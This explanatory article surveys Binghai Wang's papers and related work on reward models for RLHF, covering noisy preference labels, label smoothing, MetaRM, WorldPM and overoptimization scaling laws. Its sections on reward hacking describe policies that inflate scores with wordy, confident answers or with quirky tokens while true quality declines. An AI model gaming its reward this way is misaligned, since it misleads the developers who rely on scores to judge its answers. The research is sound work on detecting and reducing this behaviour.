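# Binghai Wang's research and the reliability of reward models

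## How reward models work, and Wang's papers on them

A reward model is a neural network that scores a language model's answers. Developers train it on data showing which of two answers people prefer, then use its scores to train the language model, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The scores stand in for human judgement on far more answers than people could read. But this training pushes the language model toward any answer that scores well, including answers the reward model scores well by mistake. Binghai Wang, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai and an intern on Alibaba's Qwen team, has studied since 2024 where these mistakes come from and how to find them, chiefly in five co-written papers.

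Training on mathematics and code often needs no reward model, because a program can check the answer. For creative writing and open-ended questions, which can't be checked this way, developers use learned reward models and language models acting as judges. Yang, Fu and colleagues note in their survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), that the scores these produce "remain proxies for the intended objective". *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for turning a pretrained model into an assistant, includes a stage that uses a learned reward model. Its developers collected no new human labels. They trained their assistant on the scores of an existing public reward model with 8 billion parameters, minus a penalty that grew with the length of the answer.

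### From human choices to a score

RLHF usually starts from a language model that has already had supervised fine-tuning, meaning training on good example answers. As Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, developers then give the model a prompt and sample two answers, and a human labeller picks the better one. The prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer make up a preference pair.

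The reward model often begins as a copy of that same fine-tuned language model. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes replacing the last layer, which normally predicts the next word, with one that turns the network's internal state at the end of the answer into a single number.

Labellers supply no numbers, though, only winners and losers. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, closes the gap by tying the probability of a win to the difference between two scores:

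P(chosen beats rejected) = sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training then minimises the average of −log P over all the pairs. A pair on which the chosen answer leads by 2 adds 0.13 to this loss, while a pair on which it trails by 2 adds 2.13, so the network changes mostly in response to the pairs it gets wrong. This is sensible when the labels are right, but when a label is wrong, a network that correctly scores the better answer well ahead incurs a large loss, and training pushes it away from that correct judgment.

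The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score would change neither the probabilities nor the loss, so a score of 3 has meaning only relative to the scores of other answers.

A scalar reward model takes an answer and outputs a number, with no explanation. A generative reward model is a language model that writes out its reasons before choosing the better answer. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* that developers mostly train generative reward models on the verdict alone, with a reward of 1 if it matches the human label and 0 if it does not. The quality of the written reasons doesn't affect that reward, but a person can at least read them.

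### How the scores steer a language model

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N sampling, which requires no further training of the language model. The language model writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user gets the answer with the highest score.

In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained is called the policy. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. One common algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to the same prompt and credits each by how many standard deviations its score is above or below the group's average. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network to predict the expected score and uses that prediction as the baseline instead of the group's average.

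Most set-ups also charge the policy for drifting. In the version that Wang and colleagues give, the quantity to maximise is

total reward = r(prompt, answer) − η × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution of outputs has moved from that of its starting model, and η sets how heavily training penalizes that movement. They give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy's answers varied, since training might otherwise collapse onto a few that score very well. It also keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. The second reason implies that a reward model's scores are reliable only near that kind of text, and training tends to move the policy away from it.

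### Reward hacking and overoptimization

Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting the reward model's errors instead of giving better answers. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, part of an online course on RLHF, describes wordy, confident-sounding answers that are no more helpful, and rare tokens (words or fragments of words) that a policy repeats because a quirk in the reward model's training made them score high. At a large scale, reward hacking results in overoptimization, in which the training reward keeps climbing, so the run looks healthy, while scores on outside evaluations peak and then decline.

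Measuring the decline with people is expensive, because every point on the curve needs new human judgements. The standard measurement, from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), used a reward model in place of people. The OpenAI team called this 6-billion-parameter model the gold model and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. The team used these labels to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against a proxy and tracked the gold score, which they did not use in the optimisation.

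The gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, and R as the gain in gold score over the starting model, two simple formulas fitted the curves:

- best-of-N: R = d(a − b d)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b log d)

Here a controls the early gain and b controls how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. The team chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000 before running the experiment up to N = 60,000, so its fit at the far end was a prediction. The reinforcement learning formula is less reliable near zero, where it implies an infinite slope.

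With invented coefficients a = 1 and b = 0.25, the first formula gives a maximum gain of 1 at d = 2. For best-of-N, the divergence depends only on N, with KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N, so d = 2 corresponds to a KL of 4 and an N of about 147. Sampling 22,000 answers raises d to 3 and lowers the gain to 0.75, the same gain as sampling about six, even though the proxy's score for the winning answer keeps rising.

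Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-N, both to raise the gold score and to bring it back down, and Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare one method with another. The methods looked much more alike when the gold score was plotted against the proxy's score, though reinforcement learning reached a higher gold peak.

Larger proxies performed better. With the policy fixed at 1.2 billion parameters and the training data at 90,000 pairs, b fell smoothly as the proxy grew. In reinforcement learning, one value of a fit every proxy size, so the peak moved higher and further out as b fell. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance, and larger ones did not need noticeably less data to start improving. Using four times as much data helped a lot, but going over the same data four times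 did not help. The team found no clean rule for how a and b changed with the amount of data.

A policy of 6 billion parameters started out better than one of 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL. Adding a KL penalty made the gold score level off sooner, much as stopping the run early would have done, and did not raise the gold score at a given KL. Gao and colleagues caution that the result for the penalty may depend on their training settings.

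Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in the gold score to optimisation carrying the answers outside the proxy's training data, where its rules of thumb stop working. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may go on rewarding length long after it has stopped helping. They looked beyond noise because simple noise would not make the gold score fall. If the proxy's score were the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing high scorers would partly select favourable noise, and the true score would rise less than the proxy's score. With equal variance in the true score and the noise, the true gain would be half the apparent gain.

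The gold model's labels in this experiment were perfectly consistent, but overoptimization still happened. Cleaner labels can improve a reward model, but they cannot prevent overoptimization on their own. As the team acknowledges, the experiment also leaves out the errors real labellers make when they sometimes prefer an answer that only appears to do what they wanted. A policy trained on human choices can exploit those errors too.

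### What later studies changed

Some newer methods train the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, but they also overoptimize. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the 2022 formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods when GPT-4's judgments replace the gold score. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length during training did not eliminate overoptimization.

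The gap that Gao and colleagues left over data has a recent answer. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, start with a mathematical model in which choosing an answer amounts to picking from a set of random draws from a normal distribution, with M noisy or exact comparisons as the only guide and K as the KL budget. The best attainable gain then grows in proportion to

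√min(log M, K)

The K comes from the limit on how far the policy may move. The log M comes from the number of answers compared. M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers, and the expected best of that many normal draws grows only as the square root of the logarithm. A hundredfold increase in data, from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000, raises √(log M) by about a quarter. The KL budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the data, since a smaller budget leaves information in the labels unused and a larger one risks overoptimization.

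Aouad and colleagues then repeated the gold-and-proxy design with newer models, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They varied M from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold gain that best-of-N reached at each size. For the smallest proxy, their formula explained 99.2% of the variation, against 57.1% for a straight line in M. Plain log M, without the square root, explained 99.0%, and it did very slightly better than the formula when the team added realistic noise, which reversed about a third of the labels. With exact labels, the square root fitted the two larger proxies better. The evidence for steeply diminishing returns therefore looks solid, but the exact curve is less certain. The study used no human labels and trained no policy by reinforcement learning; it only selected and reweighted answers already sampled. It describes the height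 of the peak but covers little of the fall beyond it, for which the 2022 curves remain the main reference.

### Wang's papers

Wang is affiliated with Fudan on all five papers, and he did the last two as an intern at Qwen. He is listed first on all of them except *RMB*. *Secrets of RLHF Part II* (Wang and colleagues, January 2024) uses votes among several reward models to find doubtful labels, and also tries to keep a reward model useful as the policy changes. Its four equal contributors are listed in random order. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, October 2024; ICLR 2025) is a broader benchmark for reward models, on which Wang is listed third and shares equal credit with the first two authors. *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, November 2024) fits the training to the quality of each preference pair, and Wang shares equal credit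 for it with Rui Zheng. For *WorldPM* (May 2025), Wang and colleagues trained on some 15 million preference pairs from an internet forum and found that scale helps on some kinds of test and not on others. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (February 2026; ACL 2026), Wang and colleagues showed that generative reward models can reach the right verdict for poor reasons.

dblp's bibliography page, *Binghai Wang*, also lists the first part of *Secrets of RLHF*, from 2023, and a November 2025 paper on scoring the individual steps of AI agents. Since February 2026, his work has turned to other subjects. In *HopChain*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) generate training questions about images; the first-listed Wang is his co-author Shenzhi Wang. In *EVPO*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) work on the reinforcement learning algorithm itself. The ACL Anthology's author page, *Binghai Wang*, adds a 2026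 system for answering questions about long documents.

Wang's views are public only through papers like these. His profile on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and data, lists him as a member of the Qwen organisation but gives no research interests. The five papers have between 10 and 27 authors each, so their findings are joint work.

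## Wrong and ambiguous labels in preference data

The gold model's labels in the 2022 overoptimization experiment were always consistent, but human labellers often disagree. *Secrets of RLHF Part II*, by Wang and colleagues, cites studies in which Anthropic's researchers agreed with the company's crowd workers on about 63% of comparisons and OpenAI's labellers agreed with one another on about 73%, where random choices would agree on 50%.

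If every pair has a right answer and two labellers independently miss it at the same rate, 73% agreement means that each labeller is wrong about 16% of the time, and 63% agreement means about 25%. Real data are messier, because some pairs are near ties and reasonable people prefer different answers in others. The dataset records mistakes, near ties and differences in preference in the same way, with one answer chosen and the other rejected.

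### Preference strength

Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models to find the doubtful pairs in HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset of about 170,000 comparisons covering helpfulness and harmlessness. All ten started from the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's language model Llama 2 and were trained on the same pairs in different random orders. For each pair, the team subtracted the rejected answer's score from the chosen answer's score in each model, then averaged the ten differences. They call this average the preference strength.

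About 25% of the training pairs had a negative strength, meaning that the ten models, on average, scored the rejected answer higher even though they had trained on a label favouring the chosen one. The share was about 15% in a second dataset, OpenAI's comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts.

A model can contradict its training labels because it memorises little about individual pairs in one pass over the data. In the team's training curves, accuracy on the training and validation pairs rose almost together during the first pass and diverged only later. At that stage, the model mostly applies patterns common to many pairs, so it gives a negative strength to a pair that breaks them.

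The team then compared the original labels with GPT-4's on the validation pairs, which the ten models had not trained on. They sorted these pairs by strength and split them into groups of 500. GPT-4's label matched the original on 16.4% of pairs in the group with the lowest strength, 54.4% in the group nearest zero, and 95.6% in the group with the highest. Each group holds only about 3% of the validation set, so the 16.4% figure describes an extreme tail and does not mean that most pairs with negative strength have wrong labels.

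Another experiment split the training data into tenths by strength and trained a new reward model on each. On the validation set, models trained on the two weakest tenths did worse than chance, those trained on the next two had about 50% accuracy, and the rest were useful. When the team reversed the labels in the two weakest tenths, those pairs became about as useful as normal data. The strongest tenth did not produce the best model, because training loss fell quickly while validation loss rose. The team suggests that these easy pairs contain simple surface patterns that a model can learn without learning much else.

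### Flipping, smoothing and margins

Deleting the doubtful pairs would throw this information away. Standard methods for noisy labels didn't suit the problem either, according to the team, because they typically assume that every label is equally likely to be wrong. The November 2024 paper, *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, instead adjusts the training for each pair. Most of its methods fit one formula:

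loss = −[t log p + (1 − t) log(1 − p)]

Here p is the Bradley-Terry probability that the chosen answer wins, and t is the training target for p. Ordinary training sets t = 1 for every pair. Label flipping sets t = 0 for pairs that look mislabelled, which is equivalent to swapping the two answers. Label smoothing sets t between 0 and 1, so training doesn't keep pushing the two scores further apart.

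The paper's main method, label smoothing using adaptive margin (LSAM), sets the target from the ten models' votes:

t = sigmoid(preference strength)

Wang and colleagues print three pairs that illustrate this effect. In the first, a user asks how to study efficiently for a test, and "That's a tough one" is labelled better than a paragraph of sensible advice. In the second, a user wants a running routine, and both answers only ask what kind. In the third, a user asks for a singer's home address, and a refusal is labelled better than an answer that supplies one.

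The slope of the loss determines how hard each pair pushes the gap between its two scores, and this push equals t − p. The table shows the push under ordinary training when the model's gap equals the pair's strength.

| Pair | Preference strength | Push under ordinary training | LSAM target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studying for a test | −5.86 | 0.997 | 0.003 |
| Running routine | 0.0027 | 0.499 | 0.50 |
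| Singer's address | 9.16 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 |

At the start of ordinary training, all the gaps are near zero and all three pairs push on the model equally, at 0.5. As the model learns the common patterns, the push from the well-labelled pair fades away and the push from the mislabelled one doubles. Once the gaps match the table, the bad label about studying pushes roughly 9,500 times as hard as the good label about the address. Under LSAM, all three pushes would be zero at that point because the model already matches its targets.

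The original label doesn't directly affect the loss in LSAM. Swapping "chosen" and "rejected" reverses the sign of the strength and therefore the target, so the loss is unchanged. The label matters only through its small influence on the ten models, so LSAM in effect trains a new reward model to reproduce their average preference.

The adaptive margin is a separate device that keeps the original label and asks for a wider gap on pairs with a higher strength. Both papers print its loss as

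−[log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) − strength]

This can't be what the team intended. The strength is a fixed number for each pair, so outside the logarithm it adds a constant to the loss and has no effect on the gradient. The intended form is presumably

−log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − strength)

With the preference strength included in the loss as a margin, the push on the address pair is still 0.5 when its gap reaches 9.16, so the model keeps widening the gap. For the studying pair, the negative margin reduces the push at a gap of −5.86 from 0.997 to 0.5, but the push is still towards the wrong label. This fits the team's observation that the margin alone does not stop a model from learning noise.

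### A better score on worse labels

The validation set comes from the same labellers as the training set and contains the same kinds of error. Wang and colleagues therefore tested their reward models on three versions of it: one with the original labels, one with GPT-4's labels, and one with only the pairs where the two labels match.

On all three, the ordinary reward model improved until about step 4,500 and then declined markedly. Step 4,500 is close to the end of the first pass through the data, which had about 153,000 training pairs in batches of 32. The margin-only model followed a similar path but dropped less. The models that used flipping or LSAM stayed stable.

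On the original labels, the ordinary model reached a higher peak score than the models trained to resist noise, but this advantage disappeared on the two sets that GPT-4 had cleaned. The January paper traces the differences between methods mainly to validation pairs with ambiguous or probably wrong labels. The models trained with flipped or softened labels did worse on those pairs and better on normal ones. A developer who chose the reward model with the best score on the original validation set would have picked the ordinary one, which produced a worse policy.

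If fitting the noise raised accuracy on pairs the model had never trained on, some of that noise must follow a pattern, such as a habit that many labellers share. Purely random errors in the training data would not help a model predict errors in other data.

### What happened to the policy

The team then trained policies with PPO. Because validation scores were unreliable, they used each reward model as it stood after one pass through the data. This didn't put the ordinary model at a disadvantage, since it was near its peak at that point. GPT-4 Turbo compared each new policy with one trained on the ordinary reward model, using 100 prompts per test. The table shows how many comparisons each new method won and lost, in that order. The rest were ties.

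| Method | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Reddit summaries | News summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive margin | 22 to 6 | 21 to 21 | 65 to 25 | 49 to 36 |
| Label flipping | 66 to 10 | 20 to 20 | 53 to 42 | 53 to 35 |
| Flipping and margin | 59 to 6 | 28 to 16 | 67 to 25 | 52 to 34 |
| LSAM | 69 to 7 | 24 to 16 | 64 to 28 | 61 to 34 |

The gain on harmlessness is large, and flipping alone accounts for most of it. The gain on helpfulness may be due to chance. LSAM won 24 and lost 16, and 40 tosses of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time. Flipping and the margin each broke even when used alone. Wang and colleagues suggest that labels on harmful prompts may be noisier, or that learning to be harmless may conflict with learning to be helpful. On the Reddit summaries, where fewer pairs had negative strength, the margin helped more than flipping.

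In one printed example, a homeless user says he wants to live in a Walmart. The policy trained on the ordinary reward model refuses to provide any information. The new policy also declines to help with the plan, but explains why and suggests local organisations that could find him shelter. GPT-4, which judged harmlessness, was instructed that a harmless answer should "prioritize empathy and respect", so some of the 69 wins may reflect kinder refusals rather than fewer dangerous answers.

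The policies were also tested on two general sets of open-ended questions. On MT-bench, which scores answers out of 10, the ordinary policy scored 5.82 and the others between 6.11 and 6.32, with LSAM highest. On Arena-Hard, where the ordinary policy's score is 50 by definition, the others scored between 52.0 and 55.3, again with LSAM highest. LSAM's Arena-Hard answers were also 14% longer, averaging 386 tokens against 338. Language models used as judges can favour longer answers, so the extra length may explain part of that gain.

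The training runs also differed. The team removed the KL penalty so that it would not mask the reward model's influence. On HH-RLHF, policies trained with the ordinary and margin-only reward models drifted quickly and erratically from the starting model late in training. With the three noise-resistant reward models, KL divergence from the starting model rose in a nearly straight line. On the summary data, the methods hardly differed. A smooth KL curve is convenient for developers, but a policy can also drift smoothly towards bad answers, so the comparisons of answers are stronger evidence.

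### Mistake or minority view

The ten models differ only in the order of their training data, so averaging their scores removes only the variation caused by that order. For the studying pair, the ten score differences had a standard deviation of 0.75 around −5.86, so another ten models would have given nearly the same average. They would also have shared any bias in the data. If most labellers favoured a confident tone, all ten models would learn to score it higher, and a correct label for a more modest answer could get a negative strength, in which case LSAM would train the new model against that label.

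The experiment with tenths of the data has a related weakness. The team selected the weakest pairs because their labels ran against the pattern the ten models had learned. A model trained only on such pairs will learn the opposite pattern and score below chance on data that mostly follows the usual one. The low score therefore shows only that the labels are unusual. Evidence that they are wrong has to come from outside the dataset, and here it comes from GPT-4.

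GPT-4 checked the preference strengths and cleaned the validation sets, and GPT-4 Turbo judged the policies, so any bias the model has could have favoured the new methods at each stage. The team reports 91% agreement between GPT-4 and human annotators, close to the 93% among the annotators themselves. That is reassuring about the judging, but both figures are far above the 63% and 73% for the original kind of labelling, which suggests that the comparisons were easier or the annotators more uniform. Even if GPT-4's labels are taken as correct, flipping every label in the weakest group of 500 would change about one in six from right to wrong.

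Cases where nobody made a mistake are more difficult. HH-RLHF mixes comparisons about helpfulness with comparisons about harmlessness, so a label that is sensible for one purpose can look wrong for the other. A labeller may also sincerely prefer short answers when most people like long ones. Preference strength doesn't distinguish that labeller's choices from careless clicks, because both go against the majority. Records of who labelled what would help to separate them, since a real preference, unlike a slip, recurs across one person's choices.

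Wang and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that all their experiments used 7-billion-parameter models. A larger model might memorise more labels in a single pass, which would leave fewer pairs with negative strength and make the votes less informative. The results therefore show only that, on this dataset and at this model size, the votes found many labels that GPT-4 also judged wrong, and that correcting for them improved the policy's answers to harmful prompts by GPT-4's evaluation.

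### Later methods for noisy preferences

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DORM*, cite Wang's strength groups as a reason to give training examples different weights. Their method starts from two measurements. They run the reward model several times with random parts of the network switched off. The variance of its predictions gives an uncertainty u, and the distance between the average prediction and the human label gives a disagreement q. The starting weight is

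w = exp(u − γq)

where γ sets how heavily disagreement counts. This treats ambiguous data quite differently from LSAM. When ten models split evenly on a pair, LSAM trains the new model to call it a tie. DORM raises the weight of an uncertain example, on the theory that the model has most to learn there, provided the label does not contradict the prediction too strongly. In a check on 1,000 hard pairs and 1,000 with artificially corrupted ratings, the hard ones had higher uncertainty (0.23 against 0.14) and lower disagreement (0.34 against 0.62).

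A second stage adjusts the weights by bilevel optimization, which nests one training problem inside another. The inner problem is to train the reward model on the weighted data. The outer problem is to adjust the weights to lower the model's loss on a trusted validation set, with a penalty for moving far from the starting weights. On RewardBench, a public test of reward models, a 12-billion-parameter model scored 85.3% with ordinary training, 86.4% with the starting weights alone, 89.1% with the second stage alone and 90.2% with both. Most of the improvement therefore came from tuning the weights on the validation set.

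Zhang and colleagues also flipped labels at random in the training data of a smaller model. With 10,000 of 50,000 examples corrupted, DORM led ordinary training by 3.6 points, but it already led by 2.7 points without added noise. For speed, their implementation gives each dataset a single weight, so it can't reduce the weight of individual bad pairs. DORM also cut the weight of OffsetBias, a dataset built to counter the known biases of judge models, from 0.16 to 0.06. The team takes this as a sign of noisy data, but it could equally mean that OffsetBias didn't resemble the validation set. Wang's result with the noisy validation set suggests a risk for DORM, which relies on a few thousand validation labels to determine what counts as good data.

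*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) proposes a bilevel reweighting method for training a policy directly on noisy preference pairs, without a reward model.

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, change how the reward model computes a score rather than correcting the labels. An ordinary reward model combines thousands of internal features, any of which can raise or lower the score. Their model represents each answer as a list of features that can't be negative and are mostly near zero, then multiplies them by a shared list of weights under the same constraints. Training treats both lists as uncertain and penalises departures from the starting assumption that they are sparse. The researchers hope that a model with few active features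 will be less able to fit odd labels and shortcuts.

Label smoothing, which they credit to Wang's team, is one of their baselines. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 40,000 pairs with 25% label noise. It scored 61.1% on RewardBench with ordinary training, 65.8% with smoothing and 67.6% with the new method. With 400,000 pairs, smoothing scored slightly lower than ordinary training, at 66.8% against 67.3%, while the new method reached 70.5%. On a newer base model, smoothing helped at both dataset sizes. The baselines did not include LSAM, so the comparison is weak evidence about targets based on ten models' votes. The new method takes less compute than training ten models, adding only 1.3% to the training time of an 8-billion-parameter model.

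Two experts also compared answers to 50 Arena-Hard prompts without knowing which policy produced each answer. The policy trained with the new reward model won 51% of the comparisons and lost 31%. It was compared with the original model before any of this training, so the test does not separate the benefit of the new reward model from that of reinforcement learning in general.

Artificial noise is also easier to handle than a habit that many labellers share. A separate test by Duan and colleagues comes closer to that harder problem by using pairs whose rejected answers are deliberately longer and better formatted. The correlation between an answer's length and its score was 0.488 for the ordinary reward model and 0.123 for theirs, which was not specifically trained to counter length bias.

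## When the answers differ from the training data

Cleaner labels give a reward model no information about answers that nobody labelled. As reinforcement learning changes the policy, its answers become less like the labelled ones. Gao and colleagues attributed most of the fall in their gold score to this distribution shift.

More labels on the old policy's answers may not fix the problem. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, start from the fact that no reward model can match human preferences everywhere. Training finds the closest fit on the old policy's answers, much as a straight line can be fitted to a short stretch of a curve. The new policy's answers are like another stretch of the curve. The best line there is generally different, and even unlimited data from the old stretch would not be enough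 to find it.

In *MetaRM*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024) sampled two answers from the policy for each of 1,000 prompts and calculated the difference between their reward scores. The variance of these differences shrank as training went on. They interpreted this as the reward model losing its ability to tell answers apart.

Scores may also bunch together because the answers have become equally good or equally bad. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a policy wrote answers in groups of eight to questions with known solutions, and in 57% of the groups all eight were right or all eight were wrong. A perfect judge of correctness would give every answer in such a group the same score.

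### MetaRM

In *Secrets of RLHF Part II*, Wang and colleagues found that their ordinary reward model represented chosen and rejected answers in much the same way. They first tried contrastive learning, which trains a network to represent similar inputs close together and different ones further apart. One variant, SimCSE, passes each input through the network twice with different random parts switched off, then trains the two results to match each other and differ from those for other inputs in the batch. Another, SwAV, does something similar with clusters. Policies trained with these reward models had steadier reward curves and gave slightly better answers, with SimCSE best overall, but both variants learn only from the existing preference pairs.

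The team's other method, MetaRM, also uses unlabelled answers from the current policy. Dou and colleagues later published it as a separate paper, without Wang. Each update has four steps:

1. Score k answers to the same prompt and measure their spread, J = (2/k²) × the sum of sigmoid(|rᵢ − rⱼ|) over all pairs of answers.
2. Take a trial step that widens the spread, from the parameters θ to θ′ = θ + η∇J(θ), where η sets the size of the step.
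3. Compute the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss L, and its gradient, on old labelled pairs at θ′.
4. Apply that gradient to the original parameters: θ becomes θ − α∇L(θ′), where α is the learning rate.

After a round of PPO with the updated reward model, the team samples answers from the new policy and repeats the process. The team wants the reward model to fit the old labels while spreading its scores for the new answers further apart.

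The formulas do not obviously do this. Suppose the chosen answer in an old pair leads by 2, so the pair pushes to widen the gap with a strength of 0.12. If the trial step raises the lead to 3, the push in step 4 falls to 0.05. If the trial step cuts the lead to 1, the push rises to 0.27. Pairs that conflict with the widening therefore count for more, but both papers explain the method by saying that pairs that agree with it count for more. In a simple model that only adds up fixed features, the update would leave a narrower spread on the new answers than ordinary training would, but the team measured a wider one. A large network may behave differently from the simple model, or the code may differ from the printed formula.

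The policies did improve. The table shows how many of 100 comparisons with the supervised model each round's policy won according to GPT-4, with human judges' figures in brackets.

| Round | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 (48) | 39 (44) | 51 (54) |
| 2 | 65 (63) | 62 (65) | 55 (57) |
| 3 | 69 (72) | 73 (69) | 67 (63) |
| 4 | 64 (68) | 67 (65) | 78 (77) |
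| 5 | not run | not run | 72 (69) |

With 100 prompts, a final drop of five or six points in any one column could easily be chance, but the drop appears in all three columns and with both kinds of judge. In the fourth round of dialogue training, the reward kept rising while perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model, worsened and then recovered slightly. Wang and colleagues took this as a sign that the reward was no longer fully reliable. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that they still need GPT-4 or people to judge when to stop.

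MetaRM's best rounds also beat ordinary PPO, by 54 wins to 15 on harmlessness, 65 to 5 on helpfulness and 62 to 31 on summaries. But the MetaRM policies had three or four rounds of training, and the papers report no ordinary reward model used for as many rounds, so some of the gain may come from the extra rounds.

An experiment by Ackermann and colleagues suggests that this could matter a lot. Their method retrains the reward model on the old labels, giving more weight to pairs that the current policy would be more likely to write. It also moves the KL penalty's reference point from the supervised model to the latest policy. With a gold model as judge, a 1-billion-parameter policy trained by ordinary PPO beat reference summaries 59.6% of the time. Moving the reference point alone raised this to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. About two-thirds of the gain needed no change to the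 reward model, although each figure comes from a single run. The reweighting was also slight, because the team raised the weights to the power 0.001 to limit noise. A pair that had become a million times more likely gained at most 1.4% in weight.

### Do small score differences mean anything?

MetaRM's trial step widens the existing gaps between the reward model's scores for new answers. If the model scores the worse of two new answers slightly higher, the step increases that error, and the method can't detect it because the new answers have no labels. The team checked pairwise accuracy only on old validation pairs, where MetaRM did about as well as ordinary training, so the evidence that it ranks new answers better comes indirectly from the win rates.

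A wide spread of scores can help training, though. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that when a reward model gives a policy's likely answers nearly equal scores, training is slow however accurately the model ranks them. The minimum time needed for a given improvement scales as the variance of the scores to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance to an eighth doubles that minimum.

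They tested this with a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, treating an existing reward model's scores as the true reward. One artificial reward model ranked every pair correctly but squeezed the scores together. Training with it raised the true reward more slowly than training with reward models that ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's pairs correctly. Across the reward models, the gain in true reward after one pass through the prompts had a correlation of 0.83 with score variance and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. In longer runs, the true reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect reward models and could start to fall.

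High variance helped little when the reward model was inaccurate. Among four public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score, but not the largest rise in the true reward.

Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, argue that the source of the variance matters more than its size. Score differences help when they separate good answers from bad ones, but differences between equally good answers give the policy something to exploit. When the question was to name a winner at Wimbledon in 2019, one popular reward model gave Novak Djokovic −1.3 and Robert Farah −19.3, although both had won titles. Jack Sock, who had not, got −18.8, slightly higher than Farah. GRPO can make such gaps matter more because it divides by the spread within each group, so a group with only trivial differences can produce as strong a training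 signal as one with real differences.

Their remedy is nearly the reverse of MetaRM. They use four runs of the reward model to estimate the uncertainty of each score, much as DORM does, and group scores that are probably equivalent. The policy's reward depends only on the rank of its answer's group. On questions with several right answers, the reward model from the Wimbledon example separated right from wrong in 99.2% of pairs without grouping, but treated equally good answers as ties in only 42.4%. Grouping lowered the first figure to 97.4% and raised the second to 52.5%.

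The team then trained policies with four reward models, two strengths of KL penalty and three tests. Grouping improved the result by more than one standard deviation in 10 of the 24 comparisons. The team found no significant losses, but in one comparison average accuracy on mathematics fell from 51.6% to 33.4% because one of three runs failed. That failure made the error range so wide that the drop doesn't count as significant. The runs also covered only one starting model, which had 8 billion parameters.

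*RRC* (2026) states a more general version of the requirement, that the gap between two scores should be proportional to the gap in quality. By that standard, equally good answers should get equal scores, and widening every gap is not an improvement. Razin's result still holds, because training is slow when answers that differ in quality get nearly equal scores.

Checking any of this during training requires an independent source of truth. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* used an answer key to compare reward with correctness on 25,600 of the policy's own answers per run. The reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy throughout 100 steps, with no sign of reward hacking. For open-ended questions, the closest equivalent is fresh human feedback. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that retraining on new feedback each round tends to reduce overoptimization, with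 diminishing gains, but that policies often fail to recover from early damage unless training restarts from the base policy. Like MetaRM, *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) adapts the reward model to the latest policy's answers without new labels. It does this during PPO and reports faster training and better results on the true reward.

### WorldPM

Another possibility is to train on so many varied answers that fewer new ones are unfamiliar. For *WorldPM*, Wang and colleagues built 15 million preference pairs from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. Each pair contains two replies to the same question, and the reply with more net votes counts as chosen. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters in one pass over the data, then measured the Bradley-Terry loss on three kinds of test:

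- **Planted flaws**, such as factual errors or polished answers that miss the question. Loss fell steadily at every model size, roughly as a power law.
- **Objective answers** in code, mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions. The smallest model did not improve on any test, and the middle one improved on some and got worse on others. Only the 72-billion-parameter model improved on all of them.
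- **Subjective preferences** from users of the comparison site Chatbot Arena, trained annotators and GPT-4. Loss soon levelled off or rose at every size, and the 72-billion-parameter model did about as well as the 7-billion one.

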